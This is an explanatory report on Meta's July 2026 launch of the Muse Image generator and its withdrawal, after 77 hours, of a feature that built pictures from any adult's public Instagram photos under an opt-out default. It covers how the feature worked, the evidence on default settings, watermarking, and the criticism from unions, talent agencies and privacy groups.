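# Meta's withdrawn Instagram image feature, and whether its launch was a mistake

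## What Meta launched and withdrew in July 2026

Muse Image is an AI image generator that Meta, which owns Instagram, launched on 7 July 2026. Users describe the picture they want or supply photographs to alter and combine. At launch, Meta included a feature that let a user type the username of any adult's public Instagram account and use that account's photos to make a new picture. Meta did not ask the account holders beforehand, and anyone who didn't want their photos used had to find a setting and turn it off. Performers, a talent agency, privacy campaigners and many ordinary users objected, and on 10 July Meta removed the feature but kept Muse Image.

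On 18 July Tom May, a freelance design and technology journalist, argued in Creative Bloq's *Meta's "regret" over its scrapped AI tool is like a burglar apologising* that such reversals look "less like an oversight and more like intentional strategy". In his account, a company launches the most aggressive version of a feature, measures the backlash and then retreats. The question is whether this explains the July episode better than the alternative, that Meta meant to keep the feature and misjudged how people would react.

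### Instagram accounts, Meta AI and the new model

Instagram is a service for sharing photos and videos. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a July 2026 earnings call that 2 billion people use it every day (Meta, 2026). Every account is either public or private. Anyone can see a public account's profile and posts, even without an Instagram account. Only followers approved by the account holder can see what a private account shares. Her Campus, a student magazine, quotes both definitions from Instagram's Help Center.

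Adults' accounts are public by default. An older version of Instagram's *Privacy Settings & Information* states, "By default, anyone can view your profile and posts on Instagram", and Be Connected's *Controlling your Instagram privacy settings*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, lists the private option as off by default. A public account is therefore weak evidence that its holder chose to publish. Some holders do need the exposure. In Fstoppers' *'Missed the Mark'*, the photographer Alex Cooke called public accounts the "lifeblood" of working photographers and dismissed going private as an answer for anyone who relies on reach. Others opened an account years ago and never looked at the setting.

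Meta AI is the company's chatbot, available in its own app, on the meta.ai website and in WhatsApp. It runs on Muse Spark, a language model that Meta introduced in April 2026. Alexandr Wang leads the unit that developed the model, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) traces the unit to 2025, when Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% non-voting stake in Wang's data company, Scale AI. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and reorganised its AI work into the new lab.

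Muse Image was the lab's first image-generation model. Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature* called it Meta's "first foray into image generation models", but Meta claimed only that it was the lab's first. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) reported that Muse Image ranked second both for generating images from text and for editing them on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which outputs people prefer. Muse Spark works alongside it, planning and reasoning about the request. Meta previewed a video model, Muse Video, on the same day but did not release it, although Weiss listed it among the releases.

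The launch included other features besides the use of Instagram usernames. Users could restore an old family photo, try on a hairstyle, or redesign a room with furniture from Facebook Marketplace. They could also circle the part of a picture they wanted changed. Instagram Stories, which vanish after a day, gained more than 30 effects that run on the model. Everyday use was free, and subscribers had higher limits. According to Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt*, Meta began with the United States and planned to add more countries and products.

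The @-mention feature, which accepted a public Instagram username, was one item on that list. Mediaweek's *Meta rolls out Muse Image across Meta AI* (2026), published the day after the launch, reported that Meta intended it for event invitations, collaborative concepts and personalised graphics. Engadget gave the example of tagging a friend to add their likeness to a picture, and saw the feature as an attempt to capture some of the interest OpenAI had drawn with Sora, an app for making videos of one's friends. But Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that users could tag any adult's public account, whether or not they knew the person, and that Meta did not notify the person tagged.

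### Seventy-seven hours

Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), appeared in the company's online newsroom at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The withdrawal notice at the top of the same page is timestamped 3:45 p.m. on 10 July, about 77 hours later. These times date Meta's announcements, and the period in which a given user could reach the feature may have been slightly different.

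Meta added its withdrawal notice to the post that had launched the product, as PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* pointed out, and issued no separate retraction. It also edited the text below the notice, removing the original description of the @-mention feature. Parts of the launch wording survive in press coverage. Thurrott's *Meta's New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* quotes Meta's promise of "an easy setting to turn this feature off at any time".

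News coverage could have led many readers to think that Meta had scrapped the whole generator. *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) makes this error in its title. *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) said that Meta had "removed its Muse Image AI feature from Instagram", which could easily mean that the model had left Instagram altogether, but Meta's edited announcement still includes the Stories effects. *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (Moon, 2026) and AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) got the scope right. The AsiaOne article reported that Meta had pulled "a feature of a recently launched AI tool".

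The withdrawn feature is easy to confuse with Muse Image, the entire model, because "feature" can mean either. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, a Reuters report by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, correctly reports at the start that Meta discontinued a feature that used public Instagram accounts, but a few sentences later it calls all of Muse Image "the feature". Clara Fulks, a content creator who founded a digital-literacy consultancy, told Straight Arrow that there was "a little bit of a misconception about what Meta pulled".

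Meta kept the Muse Image model after withdrawing the Instagram feature. In the edited announcement, Meta still describes the model as available in Meta AI and promises it to advertisers. On the earnings call of 29 July, Zuckerberg named it among the models Meta had shipped in the previous month and predicted that it would "supercharge" the company's tools for making advertisements. Meta later offered it to outside programmers through its developer site. Meta therefore gave up one way of feeding pictures into the product while continuing to expand the product. The retreat was much smaller than some headlines described, and both the strategy account and the misjudgement account have to explain a retreat of that size.

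### The word "regret"

May's title puts "regret" in quotation marks, as though Meta had used the word, but Meta's published notice contains neither "regret" nor "sorry". Meta wrote that it had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark" and that the feature was no longer available. The body of May's article does not quote Meta as expressing regret either. May describes the notice there, in his own words, as a tech-industry apology.

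Meta's executives came no closer to it in their reported remarks about the product. Shortly before the withdrawal, Wang told Axios that Meta was receiving a lot of feedback and "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be". Wang was acknowledging criticism, but left open whether anything would change. In their prepared remarks on the earnings call nearly three weeks later, Zuckerberg and the chief financial officer, Susan Li, both praised Muse Image's prospects in advertising, but neither mentioned the feature Meta had removed. On a follow-up call about the same results, the company said it was "quite optimistic" about using the model to help advertisers (Meta, 2026).

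The word "regret" comes from the headline, which invites readers to doubt the sincerity of remorse that Meta had not expressed. May's argument about strategy concerns what Meta intended when it launched the feature, so it doesn't depend on that word.

### Opt-in and opt-out

The @-mention feature included adults with public accounts unless they opted out, rather than asking them to opt in first. Adults' accounts are also public by default, so an adult who had never changed either setting could be included in other people's pictures.

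Press reports often described this opt-out default as an opt-in. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* told readers that Meta had "automatically opted" all public accounts in. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey wrote that the feature drew criticism for being an "automatic opt-in", then quoted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, demanding "a clear and conspicuous opt-in". The union was asking for the reverse of what Meta had built, because an "automatic opt-in" is a friendlier name for an opt-out default, which includes users without their agreement.

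### A photograph and the person in it

Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. A likeness is a person's recognisable appearance, whoever owns the photograph. The distinction is hard to see in a selfie, where the photographer is also the subject, but it is clear on a wedding photographer's account. The photographer usually holds the copyright, but the faces are those of the couple and their guests, some of whom may have no Instagram account and therefore no setting to change. Sarah Whittle, a social media specialist quoted by Straight Arrow, raised this problem during the launch week, asking about children's faces and about people who appear on a public profile without having consented.

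An illustrator's account may contain no faces, so the concern there is the use of the work rather than anyone's likeness. In a statement that Axios published, the Hollywood talent agency CAA listed "likeness" and "creative work" as separate things that nobody should use without documented consent. The difference also explains why the critics' objections varied. SAG-AFTRA told its members to protect their likeness, while May was writing mainly for designers, illustrators and photographers who post portfolios to attract clients.

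### Reference images and training

Training happens before people use a model. Software shows the model a very large number of examples, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the model's internal numbers a little each time. A single photograph usually has only a slight effect on the finished model. A reference image is used later, when someone asks for a picture, and it guides that one output without changing the model's internal numbers.

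In an example from Meta's technical post on Muse Image, one prompt combines several reference images: a photograph of a person, pictures of a bicycle and an item of clothing, and a drawing whose style the result should copy. Users normally supply such images themselves, but with the @-mention feature they supplied a username and the pictures came from that account. The feature could therefore produce an image of a particular private individual on demand, which training on that person's handful of holiday photos would not normally make possible.

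The law firm CMS confused the use of public posts as reference images with their use in training. In *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), it wrote that concerns about the launch centred on the use of public posts "to train an AI image generator". Meta does train on such posts, but as a separate practice. The British consumer organisation Which? explains in *How to stop Meta tracking you through Instagram* that Meta can use adults' public photos and captions to help train its generative models, and Fstoppers notes that Meta discloses the practice in its filings with the US financial regulator. A company can immediately stop accepting reference images from an account, but it cannot remove a photograph from a trained model by changing a setting, because training has already adjusted numbers throughout the model. Meta's notice of 10 July concerned only the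 @-mention feature and made no change to training.

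## How a username became a generated picture

Suppose that on 8 July 2026 someone planning a birthday party asked the Meta AI app for an invitation showing a friend with a cake, and typed the friend's Instagram username after an @ sign. The app soon produced a picture of the friend with the party's date and address. The friend had not supplied a photo for the invitation and received no notice. Meta has explained part of how the app made such pictures, but outsiders can only infer the rest, including how the software chose among the friend's photos.

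### The deleted description

Meta later deleted the paragraph about the @-mention feature from its launch announcement, but MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) quotes most of it. Marketing Edge, a Nigerian trade publication, reprinted the whole announcement, with the paragraph under the heading "Rooted in Your World". Users could mention accounts "to bring specific Instagram profiles right into your images", and Meta's first suggested use was an event invitation. Meta explained that "tagging a username lets Meta AI use public photos" to build something ready to post.

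The paragraph mentioned profiles, usernames and photos, but not faces or the people in the pictures. The Verge was more direct, telling readers in a passage quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams that the model would "incorporate their likeness into its output".

Meta also seems to have trimmed its technical post. Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) quotes a sentence from it listing four strengths of Muse Image, the last being that it "draws on Instagram for social context". In a later copy of the post, the same sentence lists only the first three.

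### From the username to a draft

The software had to check whether it could use the friend's account, and it probably did so first, since there is little point in fetching photos that the model cannot use. Meta has not described the check. Engadget reported that Instagram's existing controls on reuse applied, and Meta AI refused a reporter's requests for accounts that had reuse turned off.

Meta AI then fetched photos from the account. Meta described this step in the deleted paragraph, and The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* reports that the photos were publicly visible. But Meta has not published how the software selected them. A typical account mixes portraits with group shots, pets and meals, and a username does not reveal which face belongs to the account holder. The software may have favoured recent posts, photos of one person, or a face that recurred.

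It is uncertain which photos and videos the feature could use. Meta's announcement mentioned only photos, while the Instagram help text quoted by MacRumors covered reels and feed videos too. The Washington Examiner's *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (2026) included profile pictures.

The feature may not have needed many photos. Meta's separate "Your likeness" option lets people supply pictures of themselves for use in AI images. They take one photo in the app and can add three more to improve the results, according to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*. If the @-mention feature needed a similar number, many accounts had more than enough.

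The next step was planning. According to Meta, Muse Image works with Muse Spark to plan the layout, look up current information on the web and blend several visual references. For the invitation, the plan might include where the friend stands and how much room the lettering needs. Muse Image can also write and run short programs for details that must be exact, such as a working QR code that guests could scan to reply.

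The model then combined its reference images into a single new scene, a process Meta calls multi-reference composition. Meta says users can place each image within the text of a request, beside the words that refer to it. The model can show the friend in a new pose and in clothes she has never worn, unlike a card made by cutting her out of a holiday photo and pasting her in.

Image models generally convert reference pictures into numbers that guide generation along with the text prompt. The @-mention feature presumably fed the account's photos into Muse Image this way. Meta documented that it used the photos and that the model can combine references, but it has not explained how the feature and the model were connected.

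### Revision and extra computing

Muse Image can check and revise its own drafts, which Meta calls self-refinement. The model edits small errors in place, starts again if larger parts of the picture are wrong, and can use a tool to get better facts. In Meta's example, it lays out a magazine page containing a mathematical proof, detects that a formula is missing its division slash, and corrects it. On the invitation, a similar error might be a misspelt street name or an extra finger on the hand holding the cake.

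The model learned to revise its images during reinforcement learning, without Meta's engineers designing it to do so. In this form of training, a model tries many responses and receives a score, or reward, for each, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Revised images were better and earned higher rewards. Meta's account does not specify how it scored the images, but a reward for better pictures would make the friend's portrait more convincing whether or not she wanted it made.

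The model also improves with more test-time compute, meaning the computing it uses to answer a request. Meta found that each doubling of this computing adds roughly the same number of points to a score of how much people prefer the results. Going from eight units of computing to sixteen therefore helps about as much as going from one to two, but takes eight times as much additional computing.

The results also depend on how the model uses its computing. Meta tried generating several images and keeping the best, which helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Using the same amount of computing for reasoning worked considerably better, and combining reasoning with tools brought further gains. This makes sense for the invitation, because a model without a picture of the venue could get the building wrong in all eight drafts, while one web search might fix the problem. Meta's figures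 come from internal comparisons of the model in general, and the company published none for pictures of tagged people.

### What the Arena rankings measure

On 5 July 2026, two days before the launch, Muse Image ranked second on Arena in text-to-image, single-image editing and multi-image editing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led all three categories, and that Muse Image was ahead of Google's Nano Banana and xAI's Grok Imagine.

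Arena shows people two pictures that different models made from the same request and asks which they like better. The Elo method, first developed for chess, turns many such choices into a single rating for each model. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated D points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their contests. Equal ratings imply an even split, a 100-point lead implies winning about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Readers can therefore tell little about the quality of a second-ranked model without knowing how far its rating is from those of the models ranked first and third.

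The multi-image category most resembles the @-mention feature, since both combine several pictures. But its ratings measure how much voters liked the results, not how closely a face matches a real person's, and the people in the pictures have no special vote. The rankings show that Muse Image was competitive before the public could use the @-mention feature, so Meta did not need access to strangers' accounts to have a strong image generator.

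### What reporters made

In Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face*, the photographer Hillary Grigonis describes trying the feature on herself. Meta AI refused to make a picture of her because she had already turned off reuse of her content, even though she had to log in to her own account to use the feature. She tried other usernames until she found a public profile with more permissive settings, and the resulting picture looked a lot like the real person.

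A CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). The colleague did not know about the picture until someone told her. Two reporters' experiments confirm that a username could be enough to generate a likeness, but they are too few to show how often the likeness was good.

Grigonis also found that tagging an account could copy a photographer's style. Meta AI imitated her work when she was logged in as herself. When she used a different account, it refused to draw on her photography profile and suggested that she describe the style in words, adding, "I can match that look without needing the specific account." The refusal kept her photos out of the request, but such a block would give photographers and illustrators only limited protection against imitation.

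The refusals Grigonis reported all concerned which account she had tagged and the settings its holder had chosen. An ordinary portrait or a pirate costume shouldn't trigger a filter against harmful images, so these tests don't show how Meta AI would have handled a violent, sexual or defamatory request.

### Protection against harmful images

A Meta spokesperson quoted by Tubefilter said the company had built Muse Image "with strong controls and safety guardrails from day one". The spokesperson's examples concerned only which accounts people could tag. Meta also promised to act against content that broke its Community Standards, the rules for what people may post on its services. But in the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not name any type of picture that the generator would not make.

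Meta acknowledges on its current help page on image generation that some requests may produce images that break those standards. If a user shares such an image on Meta's services, the company may remove it and restrict or disable the account. That could limit an image's spread, but only after someone has made it. In its launch announcement, Meta invited users to download their creations and share them anywhere, and it cannot remove a picture from someone's phone or from another company's messaging service.

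Defamatory pictures are especially hard to filter because they may look entirely ordinary, while software can look for nudity or blood in a finished image. A picture of a teacher drinking in a bar might be harmless if it is set on a Saturday, but it could ruin the teacher if the caption places it during school hours. Even the party invitation could mislead people if the card presented the friend as the host of a party she had nothing to do with. Whether such an image is false depends on facts about the person's life that the generator usually does not have.

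Permission, notice and a right to delete would do more for the person depicted. By November 2026, Meta's help page described all three for "Your likeness". Users still add another person by typing @ and a username, but that person must first have supplied photos and chosen who may use them, from only themselves to everyone on the apps. Meta notifies people when someone uses their likeness, and they can delete images that show them, even unposted drafts.

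### What Content Seal can do

The party invitation would also have carried Content Seal, Meta's invisible watermark for images made with its AI. Meta applies it to pictures that Muse Image creates in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. Meta claims the watermark survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, but its launch post includes no test figures. Meta also previewed a tool that lets people check an image for the watermark.

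The watermark might help the friend show that a fabricated picture of her isn't real. If one caused trouble at work, she could run it through the tool and, if the tool detected the signal, show her employer that Meta's AI had made it. But she would need to know the picture existed and have a copy. The first person to see it might have no reason to check, because the watermark is invisible. On its help page, Meta also promises to label AI images made with its own products, and a visible label would be more useful here if it stayed with the picture.

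A picture without Meta's watermark is not necessarily real, because another company's generator could have made it. Finding the watermark also does not show whether the person depicted agreed. The critics cited by The Decoder made the more basic objection that a watermark may show where an image came from but does not stop anyone from creating it.

### Whether the feature made anything new possible

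People could already save a photo from a public account and upload it to an image generator, as Tutor (2026) points out in *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. She notes that people have long manipulated images in Photoshop, and argues that Meta reduced the effort involved without adding a new technological function. She does not offer this as a defence of Meta, and argues that AI tools worsen an existing problem by making realistic fabrications of real people cheaper and reducing the skill needed to make them.

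The factual part of the argument is correct and still applies after the withdrawal. Muse Image accepts uploaded photos, so the party host could save her friend's portrait, upload it, and ask for the same invitation. TechRepublic's *Meta's Muse Image Explained* cautioned users about uploading images that include other people without permission, a risk that did not depend on the @-mention feature.

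But uploading takes more work, because the user has to open the profile, find clear photos, save them and add them to the request. Those steps probably won't stop someone determined to harass a former partner, but they may deter someone who briefly thinks it would be funny to see a colleague as a pirate. Removing them therefore matters most for casual pictures, and more casual pictures means more chances for one to humiliate or mislead. The people depicted could not easily have noticed an increase, because they had no way of knowing how many images others were making of them, or who was making them, as TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026) pointed out.

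Meta's reason for offering the feature supports this reply. Users could already upload photos in the same app, so typing a username mainly saved effort. Meta would have gained little by adding the feature unless saving effort led people to make more pictures, or different ones. Without a count of the images people made before the withdrawal, nobody outside Meta can tell how large the effect was.

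Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Washington Examiner that the feature was "a new use of the photos they've been posting publicly for years". With the @-mention feature, Meta's software selected and retrieved the photos itself, using pictures that people had given Instagram to display. Meta was therefore more directly involved in the result than a company whose generator accepts photos that users choose and upload themselves.

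## What the default setting did

The @-mention feature included adults with public Instagram accounts from the start, whether or not they had heard of it. Meta left out private accounts and those of people under 18. *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson describing both groups as "automatically excluded" and the opt-out controls for everyone else as "easy-to-use".

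These exclusions applied to accounts rather than to the people in the photos. Meta excluded a 15-year-old's own account, but Ticong points out that Meta did not explain how Muse Image would treat photos of the same child on a parent's public account.

Account holders also could not tell whether the feature could use photos they had posted a decade earlier. The Instagram help text quoted by MacRumors limited ordinary reuse, such as remixing, to photos "shared after reuse became available", but the next sentence, about AI features, included no such limit.

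### Notice and deletion

Instagram already notified account holders when a public account used their content in a remix, sequence, sticker or template, according to the support page quoted by Thurrott. For AI pictures, Meta wrote, "You will not be notified about content created using AI features at Meta." A notification would have shown people the picture and made them aware of the feature. Without one, they had to hear about the feature from the news or from friends.

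Opting out affected only future pictures. Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) reported that existing images would remain even if the account holder turned off the switches and made the account private. Someone who opted out on the evening of 8 July could do nothing about a picture made that morning and had no list of such pictures to check. Stuff, a South African technology site, also found a warning on Meta's help page that reused content might appear in search results, depending on the other user's settings.

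### How to opt out

The control was in Instagram's mobile app. FindLaw, a legal information site, noted that the desktop version did not show it. MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* describes the same route:

1. In the Instagram app, open the profile page.
2. Tap the menu in the top corner and choose "Settings and activity".
3. Scroll down to "Sharing and reuse", which some versions listed under a heading about how others interact with the user.
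4. Find the option that allows people to reuse content on Instagram and with AI features at Meta, and turn off both "Posts" and "Reels".

The Posts switch also covered the profile photo, according to Android Authority. The Reels switch covered Instagram's short videos. iGeeksBlog's *Meta’s new Muse Image AI can use your Instagram photos* told readers to turn off another switch, for their reels' original audio, which would have mattered little for a still picture.

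The label on the Posts and Reels switches covered both reuse on Instagram and reuse with Meta's AI. A dancer who wanted other people to remix her reels apparently had to accept AI pictures too.

Meta and its critics disagreed about how hard it was to opt out. Meta had promised an "easy setting". Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, complained in *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy* that users had to work through "multiple layers of settings". Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, objected that the switches were separate and had nearly identical colours for "on" and "off". FindLaw found the control "a bit hidden" but "no major chore" to use, which seems fair. Opting out took only a few taps for someone with instructions, but users first had to know that the setting existed.

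Some people who knew about the setting may still have had to wait to opt out. MacRumors warned on 8 July that Meta was still rolling out the switches and that readers might not see them yet. Meta did not make clear whether it excluded accounts from the feature until their holders could opt out.

The other way to opt out was to make the account private. That one setting covered everything on the account, which might suit someone with forty friends on Instagram but not photographers or small shops that need strangers to find them.

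### Why people keep the default

Many people keep a default because they never notice they have a choice. Others notice but put off acting, since even a small effort now can outweigh an uncertain benefit later. People may also treat the default as a recommendation, assuming a company would not switch on something risky for everyone. Researchers add that people tend to value what they already have, so giving up a default can feel like a loss.

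The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When participants imagined living in a state where residents had to sign up, 42% chose to donate. When the imagined state counted everyone as a donor unless they declined, 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed to donate.

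Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people had consented. In seven opt-out countries, the figure was at least 98%, except in Sweden, where it was 86%. But opt-out countries count silence as consent, so their figures consist largely of people who did nothing. The difference in actual donations was much smaller, about 16% after they adjusted for other differences between countries. Adnan Arshad, Benjamin Anderson and Adnan Sharif later compared 35 countries in *Comparison of organ donation and transplantation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems* (2019) and found no significant difference in donation after death.

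One reason for the gap is that hospitals have to identify donors, and doctors often consult the family, before a transplant can happen. The @-mention feature had no comparable step between the default and the picture, so the large effect on consent is more relevant here.

Other research suggests that the effect of defaults varies widely. In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option when they had to opt in, an effect of that size means roughly 77% would end up with it when they had to opt out. Some of the studies found no effect. The effect was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

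The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Maximilian Maier and colleagues tested for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using a larger collection of studies on "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented. After they corrected for missing studies, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Defaults were only one of many kinds of nudge studied, so the result does not show that defaults have almost no effect, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.68 as a forecast for a new product.

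Privacy choices provide closer comparisons. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), by Christine Utz and colleagues, tested different cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. It found that fewer than 0.1% would agree to every kind of tracking if they had to select each one themselves. Many visitors ignore such notices, however, so the figure partly reflects impatience. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb, which often opposes Meta in legal disputes, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted the company to use their data for AI. That survey was about training, and it measured what people wanted rather than what they did with a setting.

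Meta has treated low uptake of an optional setting as a sign of low demand. Instagram used to offer end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone outside a chat from reading it, but users had to turn it on. Meta ended the option because few people used it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that the low use was unsurprising, since turning encryption on took four steps, according to Neowin's *EFF slams Meta for killing Instagram encrypted chats and blaming users*. Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* compares Instagram with WhatsApp, where Meta has encrypted chats by default since 2016 and would find it politically very difficult to stop.

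WhatsApp's users may care more about private messages, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the default. The objection to Meta's reasoning is still sound, and it also applies to opting out. If only a few people had opted out of the @-mention feature, that would not have shown that everyone else agreed to it.

### A numerical illustration

Meta has not published how many people opted out. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how a default setting and low awareness combine.

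Suppose that 1,000,000 people are eligible and 5% of them, or 50,000, hear about the setting. If people are included by default and 60% of those who hear about it opt out, 30,000 leave and 970,000, or 97%, stay in. If people must opt in and 10% of the same 50,000 do, only 5,000, or 0.5%, are included.

Greater awareness changes both results:

| Share who hear of the setting | Included under opt-out | Included under opt-in |
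|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 5% |
| 100% | 40% | 10% |

In the first row, 950,000 of the 970,000 people included under opt-out have never heard of the setting. The other 20,000 know about it and stay in. Press coverage can therefore greatly change how many people are included, even if nobody changes their mind about the feature.

The default still matters in the last row, where everyone knows about the setting. If 60% would opt out and 10% would opt in, the remaining 30% keep whichever default the company chooses. Asking everyone to answer yes or no before launch would probably produce between 10% and 40% yes answers. Neither 97% nor 0.5% is a good measure of what these people want.

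Meta wrote in its withdrawal notice that it had intended "to give people control over whether their public content could be referenced". In the first row of the example, 95% of people do not know about the switch, so they have control only in the sense that it would work if they found it.

### "Your likeness", Meta's opt-in alternative

Meta also has a tool that starts with the person depicted. "Your likeness", which relies on photos that people supply of themselves, works in the Meta AI app and in Vibes, Meta's app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. People can also add a recording of their voice. They choose who may use their likeness from four options that Meta describes on its November 2026 help page:

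- "Only me" keeps the likeness for the person's own pictures and videos.
- "Followers I approve" admits selected followers, provided that each already follows the other.
- "Followers I follow back" admits everyone with whom the person has a mutual follow.
- "Everyone" admits anyone who uses either app.

Meta says some options may be missing depending on a person's age or country, but does not say whether the app preselects one. The "Everyone" option would make a person's likeness almost as widely available as the @-mention feature did, but only after that person had supplied the photos and selected it.

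People can later withdraw permission by blocking or unfollowing a user, which prevents that user from making new pictures of them. Earlier pictures remain, as they did after someone opted out of the @-mention feature, but here the person depicted can delete them. Meta is less clear about notification. In one place it promises to notify people whenever someone uses their likeness, but elsewhere it mentions only videos that someone posts.

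The timing of this tool matters because Meta could have modelled the @-mention feature on it only if the tool came first. The basic idea goes back to at least 22 July 2024, the date of Meta's *AI Disclosures*, which covers a tool that made pictures of users from photos they provided. Users had to confirm that nobody else appeared in those photos. Meta's *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you*, last updated around August 2025, told users that "Meta AI will only generate images of you when you ask".

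Meta extended this to pictures of other people before July 2026. On a help page online by 12 March, Meta told users to add someone else to an image by typing @ and that person's username, but did not mention permission. By 2 May, Meta's *Bring your ideas to life with Vibes* was advertising videos "starring you and your friends".

The clearest evidence is a help page about remixing these videos, where Meta mentions the "Only Me" option of a permission called "Who can add you to media". A copy from 25 August 2026 is labelled "Updated: 14 weeks ago", so the text dates from mid-May. Meta therefore had a permission setting for this kind of picture about seven weeks before it launched the @-mention feature. The notifications, the right to delete and the other three options may also have existed by then, but the earlier pages do not show this.

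### The case for including people by default

An opt-out default makes a feature like this useful on its first day. At the illustrative opt-in rate of 0.5%, typing a friend's username would work about once in 200 attempts. A picture of two friends would require both to have opted in, a one in 40,000 chance if they decided independently. With 97% of users included under opt-out, that chance would be about 94%. Friends often join things together, so the real difference would be smaller, but a new opt-in feature could still look broken to most people who tried it.

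"Your likeness" partly solves this problem by letting a user send a friend a request. If the friend doesn't have a likeness, Meta invites them to set one up. Someone planning a birthday party could easily do that. A celebrity or a stranger would be much less likely to answer, and a former partner might well refuse. The opt-out default therefore made the most difference for pictures of people the user couldn't ask or didn't want to ask.

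The photos were already public, as defenders of the default can also point out. But Techopedia's *Meta’s New AI Image Tool Appropriates Your Public Instagram Photos* argues that people who opened an account five or ten years ago agreed to be visible on Instagram as it was then, and could not have known that the same setting would later expose them to AI image generation. Ticong reports that Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation made the same point to The Guardian and concluded that the setting should have been opt-in.

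Making a photo public also does not imply consent to be depicted in generated pictures. A woman who posts a holiday photo chooses what it shows, and viewers see something she actually did. In a generated picture, a stranger chooses what she wears, where she is and whom she is with.

Meta's default gave a senator and a school librarian with public accounts the same setting, regardless of what a picture of them was for. Whether it is acceptable to depict someone without permission depends on both the subject and the purpose. Cartoonists draw politicians without asking, and political satire would suffer if they had to ask.

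Meta responded to concerns about misuse by restricting what the pictures could show. It told Axios that its image tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory imagery of real people. If those protections worked, they would have prevented some of the worst pictures, but they would not have helped someone who did not want strangers making any pictures of her.

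## The objections, the withdrawal and what remained

Journalists began warning readers about the @-mention feature on the day Meta launched it, and by the end of the week a union, a talent agency and several campaign groups had condemned it. The union and the agency wanted Meta to ask people before using their photos. Meta removed the feature instead, but did not promise to ask first in future.

### From the first reports to the withdrawal

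The Verge and Wired both covered the feature on Tuesday 7 July. According to Common Dreams, Wired told readers where to find the setting that turned it off and said the feature also applied to public Facebook accounts, though Meta's announcement mentioned only Instagram. TechCrunch's early coverage described users' worries about people appearing in pictures without their permission. eWeek's *Meta’s Muse Image Brings AI Photo Creation Into Instagram, WhatsApp* quotes one user calling the feature "a privacy landmine waiting to detonate".

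By Wednesday, Public Citizen had issued a statement in which J.B. Branch, who directs the group's work on federal AI policy, objected that people's faces had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". Branch considered taking people's images harmful in itself, whether or not anyone used them to make a cruel picture. Public Citizen asked Congress for a law that would require all companies, including Meta's competitors, to get affirmative consent before using anyone's image or likeness for an AI product.

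CAA objected publicly on Wednesday evening. The agency's clients include Tom Cruise, Charlize Theron and Zoe Saldaña, according to Stan, and it had also complained to Meta directly on their behalf. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) quotes the agency as supporting new technology, "but not at the cost of individuals' rights or livelihoods". CAA asked Meta to protect people's likenesses by default and let them opt in. Axios reported that it also wanted creators to be able to restrict and monitor how others used their likeness, and to prevent false endorsements.

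SAG-AFTRA, which has more than 160,000 members, followed on Thursday 9 July with a post on X that advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out, and explained how. The union demanded that Meta make the feature opt-in and called the launch "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment". It later described the danger as "nonconsensual digital replicas", realistic AI-made copies of people who have not agreed to them. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation also called for an opt-in on 9 July in the Washington Examiner, which asked Meta for comment and received no reply.

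The dispute also came up in coverage of Meta's other products. On Thursday, Meta launched an upgraded language model called Muse Spark 1.1. Fortune (2026) covered the launch and praised the results from Meta's new image and video models, but also reported the outrage over Instagram photos.

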